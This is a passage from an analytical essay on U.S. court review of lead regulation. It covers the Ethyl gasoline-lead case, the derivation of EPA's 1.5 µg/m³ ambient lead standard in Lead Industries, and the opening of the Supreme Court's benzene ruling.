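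Since the controls ate the same meals, food cannot explain the increase. The companies objected that the higher dose was twice what anyone breathed in the dirtiest city, and that even at that dose nobody's average had passed 40. The court replied that EPA was worried about a lifetime of exposure, not 18 weeks, and that the companies were in effect faulting the researchers for stopping before they poisoned their subjects. The result at the lower dose is more useful, because some city air contained as much lead or more. The companies also pointed out that the particles in the chamber differed from those in exhaust, but EPA had considered the difference and judged it too small to matter.

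The isotope study came closer to measuring what EPA wanted to know. A man lived for 160 days in a hospital-like metabolic unit where the air contained 2 µg of lead per cubic meter, a common level in large cities. The researchers put a distinctive isotope of lead in his food so that they could distinguish it in his blood from the lead he inhaled. They concluded that he absorbed about 15 µg of lead a day from the air, which accounted for 28 percent of the lead in his blood. Preliminary results from a second man agreed.

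EPA's standard man would absorb 12 µg a day from the same air, or 29 percent of his total if he absorbed 30 µg from food. That percentage is impressively close to the experiment's, though the absolute amounts differ more. The experiment also had only two men, a very small sample of a population whose bodies and diets vary as much as these studies assumed. Its results make it hard to argue that breathing contributes nothing important, but they can't establish the average contribution across the country.

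### Lead in dust

For children, EPA added an argument about what they swallow, which had four steps:

- City dust and soil contain a lot of lead.
- Most of that lead comes from exhaust.
- Many small children eat dust and dirt.
- Children who do so absorb some of the lead.

The evidence for the first step was good. Dust normally contains 2 to 200 parts per million of lead, but city samples averaged 1,636 at residential sites and 2,413 at commercial ones. Most airborne lead came from exhaust, and airborne lead eventually settles. A National Academy of Sciences panel had found that at least half of children go through a stage of eating things that are not food. Researchers in Rochester, New York, had found lead dust on the hands of inner-city children with high blood lead levels.

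Nobody had traced lead from car exhaust into a child. An Ethyl scientist came closest to testing whether children were eating leaded dust, by checking the feces of eight children for an isotope more common in fallen dust than in paint. Six of the children had high lead levels, but none had more of the isotope than normal children did. EPA replied that the researchers had not measured how much of the isotope the children got from food and air, which could have distorted the comparison. The result also could not rule out that other children ate dust, even if these six had not.

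In May 1973, researchers in Newark reported finding no significant link between children's blood lead and nearby traffic, and said they wished their results were "more positive". By November, after adding another group of children, they had found one. Enlarging a sample is a legitimate way to detect a modest effect, but when a result changes in six months in the direction the researchers hoped for, someone else needs to check it.

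EPA acknowledged that "not all links in the argument have been established beyond dispute". Two members of its own planning office had written in an internal memo that none of the studies directly implicated exhaust in harming any human being. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, doubted the argument that children were at risk from eating leaded dust, because children young enough to eat dirt do not play in the busy streets where most of the lead falls. The majority answered that city children do play in the streets, and that the dust argument was only secondary. It also credited EPA with candor for admitting what it did not know. That admission did not strengthen the evidence, but it did not invalidate the regulation either, because the statute did not require proof.

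### Why the majority weighed the studies together

The companies criticized the studies one at a time, and almost every criticism had some merit. Judge Wright thought the studies should be considered together. He observed that if one study could settle a question, nobody would need to do any others. He quoted a Massachusetts judge who had written in 1850 that inferences from independent sources strengthen one another when they support the same conclusion.

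For example, suppose three independent studies each found a result that is three times as likely if exhaust matters as if it does not. No single study would convince a doubter, but together they multiply the odds that exhaust matters by 27. Someone who started at even odds would end up about 96 percent sure that it does.

The multiplication works only if the studies would not all go wrong for the same reason. The Seven Cities and Japanese studies both compared urban with less urban areas without measuring diet. If diet explains one result, it may also explain the other, so the second study adds little to the first. The chamber and isotope experiments add much more because they have different weaknesses. They involved few people in artificial conditions, but the researchers controlled or tracked what those people ate. The majority recognized this difference, conceding that the population studies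 might not justify the rule even when taken together and calling the two experiments especially valuable.

### Wilkey's objections

Wilkey wrote for himself and Judges Edward Tamm and Roger Robb. He had written the D.C. Circuit's vacated panel opinion, which held that EPA had misread the statute. He now called the disagreement about the legal standard a matter of semantics and said that EPA's phrase, "significant risk of harm", was acceptable if properly interpreted. But he still repeated, nearly word for word, the panel's demand for a measurable and hazardous increment of lead from exhaust. He also wanted a "scientifically demonstrated chain" from the gasoline tank to the bloodstream, which leaves little room for acting on a risk. Most of his other objections, however, do not depend on so strict a standard.

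One of Wilkey's objections was that EPA had never properly explained why it trusted some studies and not others. It had set aside the comparison between cities because it had not controlled for diet, but neither had the Daines or Japanese studies. Wilkey argued that if New Yorkers and Philadelphians might eat differently, so might people in Harlem and people in the rich suburb of Scarsdale. The majority replied that the Seven Cities researchers themselves had recommended the comparison within metropolitan areas, and suggested that the amount of lead in food may depend more on the soil the food grew in than on its price.

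The Environmental Law Reporter defended EPA's choice with a principle the majority had also invoked, that false negatives are more likely than false positives in epidemiology. This is a good defense if diets vary at random, because random variation blurs a real relationship. It is much weaker if people in the inner city systematically take in more lead from other sources, such as old paint, because that would create the appearance of a relationship with lead in the air. The two experiments are better evidence against Wilkey's objection than either argument.

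The objection about diet concerned how the Seven Cities study matched blood lead to air lead, so it was no reason to ignore the study's count of people above 40. EPA left that count, three in 1,935, out of its main table of adult blood lead levels and did not say why. Wilkey complained that the majority had supplied its own argument about early warnings from traffic workers, which was not in EPA's paper. The majority acknowledged that courts may uphold an agency only for reasons the agency gave, but answered that EPA did not need to spell out the inference because these workers breathed the same air as the public. Wilkey was more persuasive on this point, because EPA had not shown why a few exposed occupations should represent the general adult population. That omission did not affect EPA's finding that many children had too much lead.

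#### The rest of the government

Wilkey gave great weight to what other departments had told EPA. The White House Office of Science and Technology found EPA's position unsupported by the medical evidence. The Commerce Department called it largely conjectural, and the Interior Department accused EPA of a one-sided reading of the National Academy's report. The most damaging letter came from Merlin DuVal, the senior health official at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). He wrote that EPA had already decided to restrict lead for other reasons, and that its staff wanted to explore whether a health hazard "could be invoked" to speed things up. After EPA revised its case, HEW's Secretary, Elliot Richardson, still saw no firm evidence that lead from gasoline harmed the general public, though he allowed that it might leave people able to tolerate less lead from other sources.

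The majority replied that in August 1973 Richardson's successor, Caspar Weinberger, had endorsed removing lead from gasoline, as long as refiners did not replace it with something worse. It also said that the Interior and Commerce departments represented interests other than health. Among commenters with no ties to industry or environmental groups, EPA counted about two in favor of the rule for every one against.

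Weinberger's letter undercuts Wilkey's claim that the government's scientists were unanimous. The number of comments is less persuasive, since EPA conceded that most of the favorable ones offered support rather than new evidence. The majority's reply did not really cover the White House science office, which was neither a commercial department nor part of HEW.

#### Studies that arrived late

EPA's last formal comment period closed on March 11, 1973, and EPA issued the rule and its final health paper on November 28. Between those dates, EPA received the Japanese study, the isotope results in the form it used, and much of the research on children and dust. The revised Newark study was still in press when EPA issued the rule. Wilkey counted 24 submissions in the last 60 days, compared with comments from at least 218 people and organizations on an earlier occasion. Only Nalco had made substantive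 criticisms of the final paper's draft. The departments that had objected to the first two papers said nothing about the science in the third.

The majority thought the companies had had a fair chance to comment. EPA had announced that it would put new material in a public file, and it kept accepting comments until it issued the rule. Ethyl also received copies directly through a freedom-of-information suit. An industry research group that included the challengers had sent EPA the Japanese study, and a draft of one isotope paper had been in the file since May. Wright feared that the rounds of comment might never end if an agency had to announce which new studies it meant to rely on and then invite comments on them.

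Wilkey answered that no one could tell from the file which of its thousands of pages mattered. The majority also said that the late studies of children had played no role in EPA's decision, but Wilkey showed that EPA had used almost the same words about dust when explaining its decision as when listing its new information. In its own appendix, the majority then relied on the Newark study as a major one.

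The Environmental Law Reporter doubted that any of this had hurt the companies much, because EPA had not changed its approach between its second and third papers and the new studies were open to the same objections as the old. That argument is less convincing for the isotope study. It was one of only two experiments and the only one that estimated the air's contribution as a percentage, so it deserved, more than any other study, a round of public criticism before EPA relied on it.

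#### The thirty-day order

The D.C. Circuit had caused some of the hurry by ordering the Administrator to decide within 30 days. Wilkey described an Administrator whose first two health papers had been severely criticized and who now had to act anyway, and he called the result "a blind stab through a curtain of ignorance". The majority pointed to an October 19 draft of the final health paper, which predated the order. Five of the draft's eight chapters differed from the published version only in minor wording.

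The October draft is good evidence that the order did not force EPA to invent a new case in a month. But it does not fully answer Wilkey's complaint, which was also that the deadline left everyone else too little time. Without the deadline, EPA could have sent the draft back to the departments that had criticized the earlier ones and learned whether the new studies had changed their minds.

### MacKinnon's middle position

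Judge George MacKinnon agreed with Wilkey about procedure and blamed the 30-day order for the whole dispute. He would have sent the rule back to EPA for a proper comment period with no fixed deadline. He thought it entirely possible that the agency could then produce an adequate record.

On the law, he took a position between the two camps. He accepted that the statute gave EPA "strong precautionary powers" and that the danger could lie in the future, but he wanted some evidence of actual danger with a "rational, demonstrable basis in fact". He objected in particular to Wright's question about how regulators could avoid speculation when they had "only a slight or nonexistent data base".

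Wright's language there goes further than his holding, which required a significant risk and a rational basis in the evidence. On that reading, MacKinnon's standard is not far from the majority's. The judges differed more over whether EPA had met it. MacKinnon thought EPA had not yet supported its hypotheses well enough, while the majority thought a calculation, two experiments and a set of consistent but flawed surveys were a basis in fact.

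### Should judges study the science?

Two judges who voted to uphold the rule disagreed about how the court should review this evidence. Chief Judge David Bazelon, joined by Judge Carl McGowan, thought that "technically illiterate judges" were dangerously unreliable reviewers of scientific and mathematical evidence. In his view, Wilkey's panel had made plausible but simplistic judgments about technical data, and the full court risked compounding the error by responding with similar judgments of its own. He preferred that judges insist on procedures that make an agency expose its reasoning to scientists and the public, who can find the mistakes. He accepted that judges might still strike down an irrational decision, but he wanted them to be more reluctant to do so the less they understood the evidence.

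In reply, Judge Harold Leventhal summed up the courts' role as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." Congress gives agencies broad powers, he argued, because it expects courts to check how they use them. Judges learn enough engineering to decide patent cases, and he thought they could learn enough medicine to tell whether EPA was being reasonable. Approving a decision without understanding it would be worse than not reviewing it, because it would give the agency a meaningless endorsement from a court. Leventhal could not see what Bazelon was proposing if Bazelon accepted that some review of substance was necessary.

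Bazelon and Leventhal could each have found support in the exchanges between Wright and Wilkey. The two sides argued about groceries in Harlem and Scarsdale without any evidence about them, and Bazelon was right that this was a poor use of a court's time. But Wilkey had to read and understand the Seven Cities study to notice that EPA's reason for discounting it did not apply to the study's count of high blood levels. EPA's mistake was a failure of reasoning, which even a perfect comment process might not have corrected.

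Bazelon's approach also depends heavily on good procedure, and EPA's was not very good. He complained that the court had had to reconstruct from the record when each study arrived and who could see it. Ordinarily he would have sent such a record back for clarification. He let this one pass because the court's own 30-day order might have caused the confusion, and because he was satisfied that the confusion had not harmed the companies. The majority was so narrow that the rule would have fallen if he and McGowan had sided with the dissenters on procedure.

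### Deference to a decision not to act

The majority acknowledged that its restraint would also have protected a refusal to regulate. It observed that one can find support for "virtually any inference" in a record so large.

The Administrator could easily have written such a refusal. He could have said that almost no adults in the largest survey had blood lead levels above 40, that researchers had found no correlation between air lead and blood lead across cities, that paint was the main cause of lead poisoning in children, and that he preferred to wait for a larger isotope study. All of this was in the record. Section 211 left the choice to EPA, and a court would probably have upheld the refusal as rational. The Natural Resources Defense Council's suit had only forced EPA to decide whether to restrict lead.

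The ruling therefore allowed EPA to be cautious but did not require it to be. Children's exposure to leaded exhaust could have depended on who ran the agency, even under the same statute and with the same studies.

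## Lead Industries and the calculation of a margin of safety

Section 108 of the Clean Air Act gave EPA less discretion than section 211, which had allowed the agency to leave lead in gasoline unregulated. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), whose earlier suit had forced EPA to decide whether to regulate lead in gasoline, used section 108 to make the agency set a national limit on lead in outdoor air. The lead industry asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the limit, and the court refused on June 27, 1980.

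### How NRDC got a standard

Craig Oren, in *When Must EPA Set Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2012), describes an exchange of letters in 1974 and 1975 between David Schoenbrod, a lawyer at NRDC, and Russell Train, then EPA's Administrator. Schoenbrod wanted a fixed health goal, which he thought would push EPA to tighten its gasoline rule. He also worried about smelters such as Bunker Hill in Kellogg, Idaho, where children had very high blood lead levels. If EPA regulated smelters directly, it could require only what the best control technology achieves, whereas state plans for meeting an air quality standard can include measures that industry considers infeasible. Train doubted that a standard for air alone was workable when people also get lead from other sources.

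NRDC sued. As Congress wrote it in 1970, section 108 provided that EPA "shall" list each pollutant that met three conditions: the Administrator judged that it harmed health or welfare, it entered the air from numerous or diverse sources, and it was one "for which he plans to issue air quality criteria", the scientific document that precedes a standard. EPA conceded that lead met the first two conditions, but argued that it did not have to list lead because it had no plans to issue criteria for it.

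The trial judge held that the condition about plans applied only to the first list, which EPA had to publish soon after the Act passed. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Train* (1976). The court reasoned that the Act's deadlines would become "an exercise in futility" if the Administrator could escape the duty by not planning to perform it. Gaps in the science did not excuse him either, because Congress expected EPA to set standards on the best information available.

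Oren thinks this reading badly distorts the text, which joins the three conditions with "and". He is right about the grammar, but EPA's reading turned "shall" into "may", and the judges could at least cite a Senate report that named lead among the pollutants for which EPA would have to issue criteria. The judges did not weigh any evidence about lead, because EPA had already judged it harmful and the duty to list followed from that admission. Such a duty gives an agency a reason to delay admitting harm. As of 2012, EPA had added nothing to the list since lead, though environmental groups had hardly tried to force it to.

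### From the court order to 1.5

EPA listed lead on March 31, 1976 and began to summarize the science. A subcommittee of outside scientists voted four to three that the first draft was too flawed to build on and told EPA to start again. The subcommittee accepted the third draft, and EPA published the finished criteria document in December 1977 after reviewing more than 280 public comments. The record was much more orderly than the one in *Ethyl*. Judge MacKinnon, who had dissented in *Ethyl* partly over procedure, sat on the three-judge panel in *Lead Industries*, which ruled unanimously.

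In the criteria document, EPA's scientists set out what lead does to children as the amount in their blood rises:

| Blood lead level (µg/dl) | Effect in children |
|---|---|
| 10 | Lead detectably inhibits an enzyme that helps make heme |
| 15–20 | EP elevation begins |
| 40 | Anemia begins |
| 50–60 | Learning and behavior suffer in children with no other symptoms |
| 80–100 | Severe brain damage |

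Heme is the part of hemoglobin that lets blood carry oxygen. In the last step of making heme, a cell inserts iron into a molecule called protoporphyrin. Lead interferes with that step, so protoporphyrin without iron accumulates in the red blood cells (erythrocytes), where a laboratory test can detect it. This accumulation is called erythrocyte protoporphyrin (EP) elevation.

EPA decided to protect children aged one to five, who react to lead at lower levels than adults and put dirty hands and objects in their mouths. It then chose 30 µg/dl as the highest safe level for an individual child. EP elevation starts below that, but EPA considered it clearly harmful only at 30 or above. The figure was also somewhat below the levels that cause anemia and nervous system damage, and it matched the level the Center for Disease Control (CDC) already used in screening children for lead poisoning.

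Children who breathe the same air end up with different amounts of lead in their blood, and the notes to Wright's opinion explain how EPA allowed for this. Blood lead levels in a fairly uniform population are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The usual measure of their spread is a multiplier called the geometric standard deviation, for which EPA used 1.3. About 16 percent of children would then have more than 1.3 times the median level, and about 2 percent would have more than 1.69 times the median (1.3 × 1.3).

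EPA wanted to keep 99.5 percent of children below 30. On a bell curve, 99.5 percent of cases fall below a point 2.576 standard deviations above the middle, so the middle value could be no higher than

30 ÷ 1.3^2.576 = 30 ÷ 1.966 ≈ 15.3 µg/dl.

EPA used 15. This is a geometric mean, so half the children would have more lead than that and half would have less. Food, paint and other sources apart from air accounted for an assumed 12 µg/dl, and the air could contribute only what remained:

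15 − 12 = 3 µg/dl.

Studies indicated that each microgram of lead in a cubic meter of air adds between 1 and 2 µg/dl to people's blood. EPA chose 2 for children, which gives the standard:

3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 µg/m³, averaged over a calendar quarter.

The last ratio was lower than the one implied by EPA's reasoning in the gasoline case. There, EPA had calculated that a man who absorbed half his lead from air containing 5 µg/m³ would have a blood lead level of 40 µg/dl. If the air accounted for half of that level, each 1 µg/m³ of lead in the air added about 4 µg/dl to his blood lead level.

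### How far one input moves the answer

The Lead Industries Association (LIA), a trade group with 78 members, asked why the safe level should be 30 and not, for example, 35. The table shows the standard that would have resulted from that change and from several others, each made alone. It uses the unrounded mean of 15.3, so EPA's own inputs give 1.6 instead of 1.5.

| Input changed | Mean blood lead (µg/dl) | Left for air (µg/dl) | Standard (µg/m³) |
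|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Safe level 35, not 30 | 17.8 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Safe level 40, not 30 | 20.3 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 99% of children protected, not 99.5% | 16.3 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Spread of 1.4, not 1.3 | 12.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Spread of 1.5, not 1.3 | 10.6 | None | Cannot be met |
| 10 µg/dl from other sources, not 12 | 15.3 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 14 µg/dl from other sources, not 12 | 15.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
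| Air-to-blood ratio 1.3, not 2 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Raising the safe level by a sixth, from 30 to 35 µg/dl, raises the air standard by more than three-quarters. This is because other sources account for 12 of the 15.3 µg/dl, so a modest change in the total makes a large change in the small remainder that the air may supply. Setting the safe level at 40 µg/dl, where the industry's experts thought harm might begin, gives a standard of 4.2 µg/m³, not far from the 5 µg/m³ that many industry comments endorsed. Most of the gap between the two sides therefore came from one disagreement about what counts as harm.

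The spread has an even larger effect. Oren reports that published estimates ran from 1.3 to 1.5 and that a study in New York City supported the upper part of that range. EPA chose 1.3, the least protective figure, because it believed errors in testing and monitoring had inflated the New York result. Such errors do make a population look more varied than it is, so some correction was reasonable. But raising the figure from 1.3 to 1.4 lowers the standard by a factor of five. The National Research Council noted in 1980 that at 1.5 the tolerable amount of lead in air would be zero.

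The promise to protect 99.5 percent of children also depended on a national average. If the remaining half a percent were spread evenly, about 25,000 of the five million children in city centers would still be above 30 µg/dl, and the actual share there would have been higher because these children got more lead from sources other than air. If those sources contributed 15 µg/dl instead of the 12 that EPA assumed, center-city children would have a mean of 18 in air that just met the standard, and about 2.6 percent of them, or 130,000, would exceed 30. EPA acknowledged that the true contribution from other sources might be higher than 12 but declined to use a higher figure because it would produce "an exceptionally stringent standard".

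### Effects that only a laboratory can find

LIA mainly argued that Congress had authorized EPA to protect people only from effects known to be clearly harmful. It called EP elevation "subclinical", a biological response to lead that makes nobody ill. It thought the first clearly harmful effect was anemia, which appeared in children at blood lead levels well above 40 µg/dL.

Wright answered that "subclinical" describes how doctors find an effect. They find a clinical effect by observing or examining the patient, and a subclinical one with a laboratory test. Either kind can be serious, and EPA's scientists had noted that lead can kill a child who has shown no earlier symptoms. Medical experts also told EPA that doctors increasingly try to catch disease at the subclinical stage, for instance by checking for abnormal electrical activity in the heart.

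That answers the argument from the label, but it does not show that EP elevation is harmful. To show harm, EPA relied on its criteria document, which described EP elevation as a sign that lead has begun to interfere with making heme and with the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy. The document raised two further effects only as possibilities: the body may have used up some of its spare capacity for making heme, and lead may be disrupting similar proteins in the kidneys and nerves. CDC's screening program gave firmer support because it treated EP elevation at 30 as a sign that a child had absorbed too much lead. Two of LIA's own experts agreed that this was sound preventive practice.

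LIA could fairly reply that a good reason to examine a child is not necessarily proof of injury, since a screening test is meant to identify children before anyone knows whether they are sick. Wright thought the comparison helped EPA for two reasons. Congress had told EPA to be preventive too, and EPA could act only through the air standard, whereas CDC could follow up a high reading by treating that child.

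EPA did not treat every measurable change as harm. It disregarded the enzyme effect at 10 µg/dl, and in the final rule it called EP elevation between 15 and 30 only potentially harmful. The Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NAAQS for Lead and Ozone* (1981; NAAQS are national ambient air quality standards) overstated the agency's position when it said EPA's duty extended to "all observable effects". The court noted in its opinion that EPA had claimed no such authority.

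#### No need for a medical consensus

LIA sometimes went further and suggested that EPA had to show a medical consensus that the effects were harmful. The court found no such requirement in section 109, which directs EPA to allow "an adequate margin of safety". A Senate committee had explained in 1970 that margins of safety protect against "hazards which research has not yet identified". EPA could hardly protect against such hazards if it first had to show a medical consensus about them.

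LIA cited a Senate report that called the air standards a "national minimum", and argued that EPA should therefore do the minimum. Wright read the phrase to mean that states could set stricter limits. He concluded that Congress had directed EPA "to err on the side of caution", and that the agency needed only evidence in the record to support its conclusions about health.

Reputable experts had testified on both sides. As in *Ethyl*, the court asked only whether EPA's choice was reasonable and supported by the record, and did not decide which experts were right. It would presumably have upheld a threshold of 35 or 40 on the same terms if EPA had explained it.

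A study by the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman would have made the choice of 30 µg/dl look less cautious. He estimated children's past exposure from the lead in their teeth, and reported that those whose blood lead had averaged 35 did significantly worse on psychological tests than those who had averaged 24. EPA received the study after the comment period had closed, and LIA complained that the agency had relied on it without allowing comment. EPA denied this, pointing out that its calculation used only nervous system damage at 50 and above, and the court accepted the denial. If Needleman was right, the margin between 30 and damage to the nervous system was much smaller than the 20 µg/dl EPA thought it had left, and perhaps did not exist.

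#### Cost and feasibility

St. Joe Minerals, a lead producer that had also sued, argued that an "adequate" margin must be one that industry can afford. EPA (1978) had warned, when it announced the standard, that some smelters might not be able to meet it. The court held that EPA may not consider cost or technical feasibility when it sets an air quality standard, because Congress had mentioned those factors in other sections of the Act but left them out of section 109. A company that could not comply would have to ask Congress for relief. The Supreme Court unanimously took the same view of cost in 2001.

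### One margin or several

St. Joe also objected to how EPA had calculated the margin. It wanted EPA to find the highest concentration of lead in air that protects health, and then reduce that figure once by an adequate margin. St. Joe and LIA pointed out that the statute uses the singular "margin". They argued that EPA had instead been cautious in choosing the 30, the 99.5 percent, the 12 and the 2, and had added a further margin by counting large particles that people do not breathe deeply into their lungs.

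The worry behind the grammatical point is sound, though the point itself is weak. Suppose an agency chooses three independent inputs so cautiously that each has only a one in ten chance of being too lenient. The chance that all three are too lenient is one in a thousand. The final standard may then be far stricter than anyone decided it should be, and nobody will be able to tell from the standard itself. The Environmental Law Reporter, which generally approved of the ruling, thought this challenge appeared reasonable.

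The court held that nothing in the Act requires EPA to add its margin of safety at the end of its calculation. EPA said it had allowed for safety at only two points, the 30 and the 99.5 percent, and that the other inputs were its best estimates from conflicting evidence. Wright admitted there is "no bright line" between a best estimate and a safety allowance, but thought the difference was real. He asked only whether EPA's choice of each input was reasonable on the evidence.

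The evidence mostly supports EPA's account. The 12 was the midpoint of a range from 10 to 14, and the spread of 1.3 was at the lenient end of its range. The ratio of 2 was the top of the range for the general population, but studies of children had found ratios from 1.2 to 2.3. EPA's analysis of three studies, including an experiment with adults in a sealed chamber, gave ratios of 1.7, 1.8 and 1.95. Averaging them would have produced a standard of about 1.65, so rounding up to 2 made the standard roughly a tenth stricter. LIA preferred a ratio of 1.3, which apparently came from a du Pont scientist's study that several other experts had severely criticized.

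EPA admitted to being cautious in the two remaining choices, the 99.5 percent figure and the figure of 30. LIA and St. Joe had both used 99.5 percent in their own proposed calculations, and LIA did not contest it in court. What remains of the complaint about stacked margins is therefore mostly an objection to the choice of 30, which repeats the argument about subclinical effects.

The objection about large particles was that they seemed to be counted against industry twice, since they settle as dust and the 12 µg/dl from other sources already covered dust that children swallow. EPA replied that the 12 µg/dl was a minimum national average, and that children near a smelter swallow much more dust. This justifies controlling the particles near smelters, but it also shows that a single national figure poorly described the most exposed children.

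The effect of a margin of safety depends on where in the calculation an agency applies it. Reducing the safe blood lead level by 10 percent, from 30 to 27 µg/dl, cuts the final standard by almost half, rather than the 10 percent that would come from reducing the standard directly, because the 12 µg/dl from other sources stays the same. An agency that builds caution into several steps should at least calculate how each one changes the result, which St. Joe's method would have made easier to see. But that method requires EPA to first identify a concentration in air that it can confidently call safe, and EPA rejected the method for lead because children's exposure came from so many sources. A House committee also observed in 1977 that many pollutants have no sharp line between harm and safety, so a margin subtracted at the end may protect people less than it appears to.

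EPA did use the simpler method for ozone. It concluded that harm occurs somewhere between 0.15 and 0.25 parts per million and set the limit at 0.12. Environmental groups thought this was too lenient, since some evidence suggested harm below 0.15, and the new limit was looser than the old one of 0.08. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new limit in 1981 with the same deference it had shown in the lead case.

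### Two routes to the same number

EPA proposed a standard of 1.5 µg/m³ in December 1977 and adopted the same standard in October 1978, but with different reasoning. The proposal treated EP elevation as harmful from the lowest level at which researchers had detected it, 15 µg/dl, and made 15 the target for the average child. After criticism from industry, EPA doubled the level it considered harmful to 30. It also adopted the lognormal step, which brought the target average back down to 15.

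LIA argued that EPA had decided on the standard in advance, and the arithmetic shows why LIA was suspicious. EPA changed its calculation in two ways, yet the standard stayed at 1.5 µg/m³. If EPA had only raised the harmful blood lead level from 15 to 30 µg/dl, the standard would have been (30 − 12) ÷ 2, or 9 µg/m³. If it had only added the lognormal step, the average child could have had no more than 7.6 µg/dl, which is less than the 12 that came from sources other than air, so no air would have been clean enough.

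The court answered that LIA and its experts had recommended and used the lognormal method themselves, and that they had never objected to it during the rulemaking, even though EPA had said in the proposal that it might be overprotective. The court inferred that LIA disliked the result more than the method. This is a good reason to rule against LIA on this point, but it does not explain the coincidence.

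The other answer is better. In the proposal, EPA had hesitated to use the lognormal step because 15 was already a cautious figure, the lowest level at which anyone had found the effect. Moving to 30 removed that caution, so it made sense to allow separately for variation among children. The two changes therefore belong together, but they did not have to cancel out so exactly. With a spread of 1.4, the final standard would have been about 0.3.

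Oren also suspects that EPA worked backward, but he thinks it did so to avoid a stricter standard. EPA had treated 2 µg/m³ as safe when it issued the gasoline rule, and the rejected first draft of its criteria document had proposed 5. Its analysts estimated that a standard of 1.5 would cost $200 million more than a standard of 2. David Hawkins, the EPA official who supervised the lead standard, later testified that in his experience the Administrator had cost figures in front of him when deciding on air standards. This evidence is circumstantial, and the figure of 30 at least had a basis outside EPA, since CDC had adopted it in 1975. But EPA said it did not go above 12 because the standard would become too strict, and that reason is hard to explain as a purely scientific judgment.

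A court that checks each input separately is unlikely to notice if an agency chose its inputs to reach a standard it had already picked. In *Lead Industries*, nearly every input had a plausible range, and by choosing within those ranges EPA could have defended a standard anywhere from close to zero to more than 4. To find out whether EPA had picked the standard first, a judge would have had to ask how it chose the inputs together. Taking the inputs one at a time therefore made things easier for EPA, whereas the panel in the first gasoline decision had been too hard on the agency by taking the studies one at a time, since weak studies can support one another.

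### Uncertain amounts and uncertain hazards

Everyone in *Lead Industries* agreed that lead is a poison and that children had it in their blood. They disagreed about amounts, such as how much the air contributed and how much a child could tolerate. Scientists could measure these amounts roughly, and EPA could repeat the calculation when the measurements improved. EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2008) eventually cut the limit to a tenth of the original.

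Uncertainty about whether something is harmful at all calls for a different judgment. Let *p* be the probability that an exposure is harmful, and *h*(*x*) the harm that an amount *x* would do if it is. The expected harm is then

*p* × *h*(*x*).

A margin of safety reduces *x*. It does not tell an agency whether *p* is high enough to justify acting, and an agency that knows nothing about *h* cannot calculate how large the margin should be. In *Reserve Mining*, nobody knew whether asbestos fibers in drinking water cause cancer. Regulators had no equivalent of the 30 to start from and no ratio to divide by. They could sensibly filter the water anyway, but they could not have derived a safe number of fibers per liter as EPA derived 1.5. (Even for a proven hazard, the method fails if no exposure is known to be safe.)

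The dispute over EP elevation falls partly between the two kinds of uncertainty. Scientists could measure the effect well but disagreed about whether it was an injury. They already knew that more lead disrupts the same process further and eventually causes anemia, so EPA was deciding at what point in a known progression harm begins.

The Senate committee's remark about unidentified hazards does not extend the margin of safety to substances that nobody has shown to be harmful. Section 109 applies only to pollutants that EPA has listed, and EPA could list lead in 1976 only because it had judged lead harmful. The unidentified hazards were therefore further effects of a substance already judged harmful.

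LIA argued that the standard should have to meet the same strict test as listing, and quoted the footnote from *Ethyl* in which Wright had read "adverse effect" as actual harm. Wright replied that the footnote was about listing under the 1970 text, not the standard that follows. In 1977 Congress made the listing test precautionary as well, extending it to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. EPA can now be cautious at both stages, but under separate statutory wording. Because *Lead Industries* is about how strict a standard can be, an agency that wants to restrict something before anyone knows whether it is dangerous has to find that authority in the statute's test for when it may act.

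## The benzene and vinyl chloride rulings: limits on precaution

On July 2, 1980, five days after the D.C. Circuit decided *Lead Industries*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Benzene is an industrial chemical and ingredient of gasoline that causes leukemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted amount in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. The industry accepted that benzene causes cancer but disputed whether OSHA could tighten the limit without first finding that workers at 10 ppm faced a risk large enough to matter.

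### How OSHA got from 10 to 1

OSHA's evidence linking benzene to leukemia came mostly from heavily exposed workers. A government study of two Ohio plants found that people who had worked there in the 1940s developed leukemia at at least five times the expected rate. OSHA first believed the air in those plants had contained no more than 15 ppm of benzene, which would have been a strong reason to lower the limit. During the hearings it learned that some exposures had been much higher, and it conceded that nobody could link the extra cases to a particular concentration.

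That left one study of exposures below the old limit. Dow Chemical had found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, and the three had apparently been exposed to no more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in about one such group in 900. But the researchers did not attribute the deaths to benzene, because the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and because nobody with much higher exposures had died of leukemia. OSHA said only that the study was consistent with the others.

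OSHA filled the gap with a general policy on carcinogens. It presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and it read its statute to require the lowest feasible limit in that case, which it took to be 1 ppm. Evidence about 10 ppm therefore hardly mattered. When OSHA proposed the limit, it asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. The companies could not have rebutted the presumption, since even their own witnesses agreed that only a limit of zero would protect every worker with certainty.

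### A minimum-risk requirement

No opinion in the case won five votes. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality of three, and Justice Lewis Powell joined most of the opinion. The four relied on the Occupational Safety and Health Act's definition of a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment." Stevens argued that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, since few people consider driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. Before issuing any permanent standard, OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that the new rule would reduce it. An agency cannot meet this minimum-risk requirement by showing only that some risk exists.

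Another provision of the Act, specific to toxic materials, requires the Secretary to choose the standard that best assures, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health." Stevens thought this provision governed how strict a standard should be and applied only after OSHA had met the trigger. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four justices, answered that a general definition should not override a specific command. He added that Congress had debated the toxics provision at length, with members worrying that it would require eliminating all risk, and that nobody had suggested the definition already prevented this.

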